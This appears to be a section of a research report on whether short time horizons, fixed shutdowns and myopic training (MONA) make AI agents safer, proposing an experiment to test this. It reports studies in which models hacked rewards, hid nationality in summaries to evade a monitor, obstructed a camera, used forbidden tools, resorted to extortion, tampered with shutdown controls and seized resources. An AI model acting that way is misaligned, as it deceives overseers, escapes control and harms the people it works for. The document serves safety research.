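The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, whose author disclaims any expertise, proposes giving an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) a utility that falls permanently to zero at a set time. A deceptive plan takes time to work out and more time to succeed, and meanwhile the oracle gives up some of the utility it could get by answering honestly. If the cut-off comes before the plan succeeds, the oracle loses utility by deceiving and gains none. The author suggests that the oracle might even reveal such a plan to people, since it would have no use for it.

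Suppose an oracle earns 1 unit a day by honest answers. A deception would halve this for 30 days and then bring in 10 units a day. With a cut-off after 31 days, honesty earns 31 units and deception 25. One more day puts deception ahead, 35 to 32. So the designer has to know quite precisely how long a deception would take, and for plans that nobody has thought of yet, that isn't possible. (These figures, and the other calculations in this section without a named source, were worked out for this report.)

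The oracle also needs a clock. An AI whose utility depends on a clock reading could give itself more time by stopping the clock, so the author proposes special hardware based on a physical process that the AI can't alter, such as radioactive decay.

Instead of a fixed date, a designer could choose a moving window, so that the AI always cares only about, for example, the next hour. Such an AI never plans more than an hour ahead, whereas an AI with a cut-off 30 days away can make a 30-day plan on its first day. But the AI also ignores penalties that come after the window. In the earlier example, a penalty of half a prime an hour deterred the prime-finding program from a raid worth 10 primes when it had more than 20 hours left. With a one-hour window, the program would count only the first half prime of that penalty, so it would raid at any time, even with 1,000 hours left.

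### Work that outlasts the limit

Some of the work people want from AI takes years, such as Carlsmith's examples of helping a company grow over the next five years and managing retirement savings. But he sees no strong commercial argument for AIs that care about the unlimited future, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. He also thinks people could probably get a large amount of useful intellectual work from AIs that look only a short way ahead.

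A company could try to divide a long project into short tasks and have people judge each one, but an AI can make short-term results look better than they are. For example, a company that rewards an AI for code that passes today's tests may get code that passes them but doesn't work well for customers. The company could instead base the reward on how the code performs over the following months. Each change like this makes the reward depend on results over a longer period, and a company will find it hard to avoid such changes if its competitors make them.

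It is unclear how much a company would lose by relying on short-horizon AIs. Forecasts of business and politics several years ahead are poor whoever makes them, so people who set the strategy themselves and use these AIs for the engineering might not fall far behind. That seems a reasonable hope for five-year plans, but the argument is less convincing for month-long projects, where planning ahead clearly helps.

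### More capable systems need less time

A lifetime that is too short for one AI to gain power may be long enough for a more capable one. If a better oracle could complete the deception in 20 days instead of 30, it would earn 120 units by deceiving people before the same 31-day cut-off, compared with 31 by being honest. The designer would have to shorten the lifetime with each new model, which would leave time for less useful work unless the model also did that work faster.

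METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the longest its current tasks can reliably measure.

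These are hours of human work, so a model that did 16 hours of skilled work in one hour would fit two working days into a one-hour lifetime. If an operator ran 100 copies in parallel, they would have 200 working days in total. More copies wouldn't shorten every delay, since all of them would still have to wait for an administrator who takes a day to reply. METR's tasks don't test whether a model can seize anything, but METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had gained access to outside systems belonging to the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July.

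### Shortening the horizon used in training

A developer can also leave an AI's lifetime unchanged and shorten the period over which it is rewarded in training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. They focused on hacks with several steps, in which an early action does nothing by itself but allows a later one to earn a high reward.

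In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of an episode also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") removes this connection by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer bases this approval on how useful the action looks for what comes later, without observing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

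The prime-finding program can learn different behavior for the same lifetime, depending on how many hours training counts. Suppose it will run for 100 hours, and training counts only the hour in which it acts. Searching earns 1 prime in that hour and taking over the extra machines earns none, so it learns to search and finds 100 primes in total. If training counts two hours, taking the machines earns 3 primes and searching earns 2, so the program takes the machines in its first hour and finds 297 in total. With the one-hour training horizon, it would learn to take the machines only if the overseer's approval for doing so exceeded the approval for searching by more than the value of 1 prime.

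In one of three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The model earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the difficult cases. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program could pass. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. When trained with MONA instead, the model earned less reward but did better on the good tests.

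In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances kindly and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor almost never reacted. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

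The third experiment comes closest to a seizure of control. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each of two blocks it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can push in both blocks and score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised a single step pushed in one block, as intended, while agents with longer horizons obstructed the camera. With less accurate approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to manage the task. But even with very inaccurate approval, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the agent obstructing the camera.

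The agent in this experiment used value iteration, which computes the best policy for a given number of steps left. The result is therefore directly relevant to fixed stops, because the agent interferes with the camera only if it plans far enough ahead for the second block to count. But its planning window moves forward with each step, whereas the time before a fixed stop runs out. None of the three experiments varied the time left. In the two with the language model, every episode had two steps under both methods.

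Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has limits. It doesn't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers. Each step must therefore be too small for the agent to do serious harm within it, and for a highly capable agent that may be very small. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's present judgement. The protection also fails if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision a fixed model then made from it, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone.

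MONA also limits an agent's performance. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer wouldn't approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues see the method as preparation for far more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

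### Why the trained model's goals can still be long-term

A developer chooses how far into the future rewards count during training and how long an episode lasts, but doesn't directly choose how far ahead the trained model's goals extend. Shortening one of these three horizons doesn't shorten the others.

MONA does not shorten the episode, and the agent's behaviour can still extend over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which learn by predicting one piece of text at a time but write coherent paragraphs. They also warn that MONA only removes a reason for training to produce multi-step hacks. A model that acquired a "character" from earlier training may still pursue hacks that the later training never rewarded.

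Short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals either. Training can reward only what a model does during an episode, and many goals lead to the same behaviour there. For example, if developers train an AI to be harmless in thousands of ten-minute conversations, it may learn to avoid causing harm during the conversation. But Carlsmith points out that it could instead learn to prevent harm in the distant future as well, which nobody intended. An AI with either goal might behave the same way in every ten-minute conversation.

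A model could even do well in short episodes because of a long-term goal. If it wants something years away and understands that training would change it if it performed badly, it has a reason to perform well now. It would then earn as much reward as a model that wants only the reward, so reward alone would not lead training to favour either. How likely this is depends on which kinds of goals training tends to produce, and there is little evidence about that so far.

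A short lifetime limits what one run of the model can do. But if the model's goals concern what happens after the stop, it may use its run to advance them, for instance by leaving instructions for later runs. Operators who rely on a short lifetime would therefore also have to prevent one run from passing anything on to the next.

### Tests of AI agents under time pressure

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) report the effect of time pressure separately from five other kinds of pressure. They gave twelve language models tasks in 979 invented workplace scenarios. Each task had a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one. The instructions said that either tool would complete the task, but the safe one always returned an error. If the model didn't use the harmful tool, it received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, with up to twelve turns to respond to each.

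On average, the models used the harmful tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end of the pressure messages.

| Kind of pressure | Scenarios in which models used the harmful tool |
|---|---|
| Financial losses | 49.0% |
| Little risk of detection | 48.2% |
| Shortage of computing resources | 48.2% |
| Time | 46.4% |
| Threats to the agent itself | 45.3% |
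| The prospect of more power | 42.8% |

Time pressure had about the same effect as the other five pressures. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name made a larger difference, raising the average from 46.9 to 64.2 percent. Time was the most effective pressure for OpenAI's o3 (12.6 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (81.8 percent), but in both cases it exceeded the shortage of resources by less than a percentage point.

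These figures can't show the effect of a nearer deadline alone. As the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour over the series of time-pressure messages, the stated losses from delay rose from under 5 percent to over 95 percent, the resources on offer grew more than twentyfold, the interval between progress checks shrank from a month to a second, and the messages came from increasingly senior people. The score counts any use of the harmful tool during the run, so some of the rise may reflect additional turns and repeated failures of the safe tool. The deadline also applied only to the task, and the agent had no reason to expect its own reward to end then.

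In Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment (June 2025), models worked for fictional companies that had scheduled their replacement, and some resorted to extortion or leaked information. A scheduled replacement is both a deadline and a threat, so the study can't separate their effects. A model might respond the same way to a replacement a year away, or not respond at all to a harmless stop an hour away. PropensityBench's threats to the agent itself have a similar problem, because they combine replacement with reduced functions and closer oversight.

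In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid dramatic threats. They gave ten models seven ordinary computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut that was usually against the rules. Several tasks involve limited time. In one, the agent has to submit its analyses before its virtual machine is taken out of service, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls to keep the machine. In another, it could get around a short lifetime by leaving hidden notes for its future sessions.

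The models took the shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those runs. Each task came in eight versions, most of which differed from a comparison version in only one respect. When the official procedure couldn't complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

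The deadlines in these tasks were the same in every version, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of time left. It does help show how a deadline might work, since a near deadline can make a task feel urgent and can also leave too little time for the permitted route. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a clear effect when the permitted route was closed but not when they emphasised the importance of success. This fits the earlier example in which the prime-finder seized machines because permission would have come too late. The evidence would be stronger if the route had been closed by a lack of time rather than a mechanical block.

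In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) ran a travel-planning task for more than 50 steps instead of the usual 10 to 20, without corrective feedback. The agents then broke more rules, especially the user's own requirements, such as the budget. Unreliable tools had a similar effect.

This result is weak evidence for short lifetimes because a longer episode also gives an agent more text to keep track of and more chances to make mistakes. Breaking a trip's budget isn't a way of gaining power, and nothing in the result suggests that the agents were looking further ahead. In a later experiment, Jiang and Tang did use deadlines, for instance by forbidding flights when only a flight would arrive in time. These deadlines made the task impossible under the rules, so their effect can't be separated from the effect of having no permitted way to succeed.

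Time left is also hard to separate from what has already happened. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes pressure as building up over a run as resources are used up and the stakes rise, so two agents based on the same model can be under very different pressure. In an ordinary 100-step run, an agent with five steps left has also been through 95 steps of errors, refusals and spent budget. Comparing its early and late behaviour would mix the effect of having little time left with the effect of that history.

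### An experiment that would separate the effects

A cleaner test would keep the task and stakes the same and vary only the number of steps left and how long an optional resource takes to make up for the effort of acquiring it.

An agent processes records on its own machine for 6, 24 or 96 steps, and then the operator switches it off, as after every job. On that machine it can process 960 records in every version, at 160 per step in the shortest run, 40 in the middle one and 10 in the longest. Another team's idle servers would triple its speed, but the rules forbid using them without permission. Setting them up takes 2, 8 or 32 steps, during which the agent processes nothing. Counting the set-up, an agent that used the servers would catch up with the number of records it would have processed without them after 3, 12 or 48 steps.

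The table shows how many records the agent would process if it began by taking the servers.

| Steps left | Set-up of 2 steps | Set-up of 8 steps | Set-up of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,920 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 2,640 | 1,920 | 0 |
| 96 | 2,820 | 2,640 | 1,920 |

The three versions with 1,920 records matter most. In each, taking the servers doubles the agent's output from 960 records to 1,920, but the stop is 6, 24 or 96 steps away. An agent that responds only to what it can gain should take the servers equally often in all three. If it takes them more often with 6 steps left, the nearness of the stop affects its choice even though the gain is the same. In the versions with 0 records, the servers wouldn't be ready before the stop. An agent that takes them anyway either has a reason unrelated to the task or hasn't worked out that they won't help.

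Some details could spoil the comparison. A single command should start the set-up, so that a longer set-up doesn't require the agent to break more rules. Every run should continue from the same recorded opening, so that an agent with few steps left hasn't been through more setbacks than the others. The instructions should give the number of steps left in the same neutral sentence each time, without mentioning urgency, replacement or consequences. They also have to state the rule about the servers clearly. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that earlier studies found high rates of resistance to shutdown, much of which a later analysis traced to ambiguous instructions.

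If the stakes are kept equal, the agent works faster per step in the short runs, and it might notice this. A second set of runs, with the same speed in short and long runs, would show whether this matters, though the stakes would then differ.

The experiment also needs a version in which the rules allow the agent to use the servers. If a model then uses them when they are worthwhile and leaves them alone when they aren't, it understands the trade-off, and its behaviour in the forbidden version reflects what it is willing to do. If it can't tell when they are worthwhile even with permission, the forbidden version reveals little about incentives. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a similar check by comparing permitted shortcuts that were useful with ones that weren't.

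Such a test would take many runs, because the behaviour is rare. Researchers would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent at the usual significance level. The nine versions in the table would therefore take about 1,260 runs per model. For comparison, *Instrumental Choices* had 21 runs for each model under each of its eight conditions.

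After getting the basic results, researchers could add one complication at a time. They could describe the stop as replacement by a newer model, to measure the effect of the threat alone. Or they could let the agent request the servers and receive an answer after 12 steps, which would be too late in the shortest run but not in the others.

The same runs could test whether a short training horizon leads to short-sighted behaviour. Researchers would train two copies of a model on other tasks, one with MONA and one with ordinary reinforcement learning over whole episodes, and then give both the forbidden version with a set-up of 8 steps. If the MONA copy took the servers with 96 steps left but left them alone with 6 left, it would be planning further ahead than its MONA training had rewarded.
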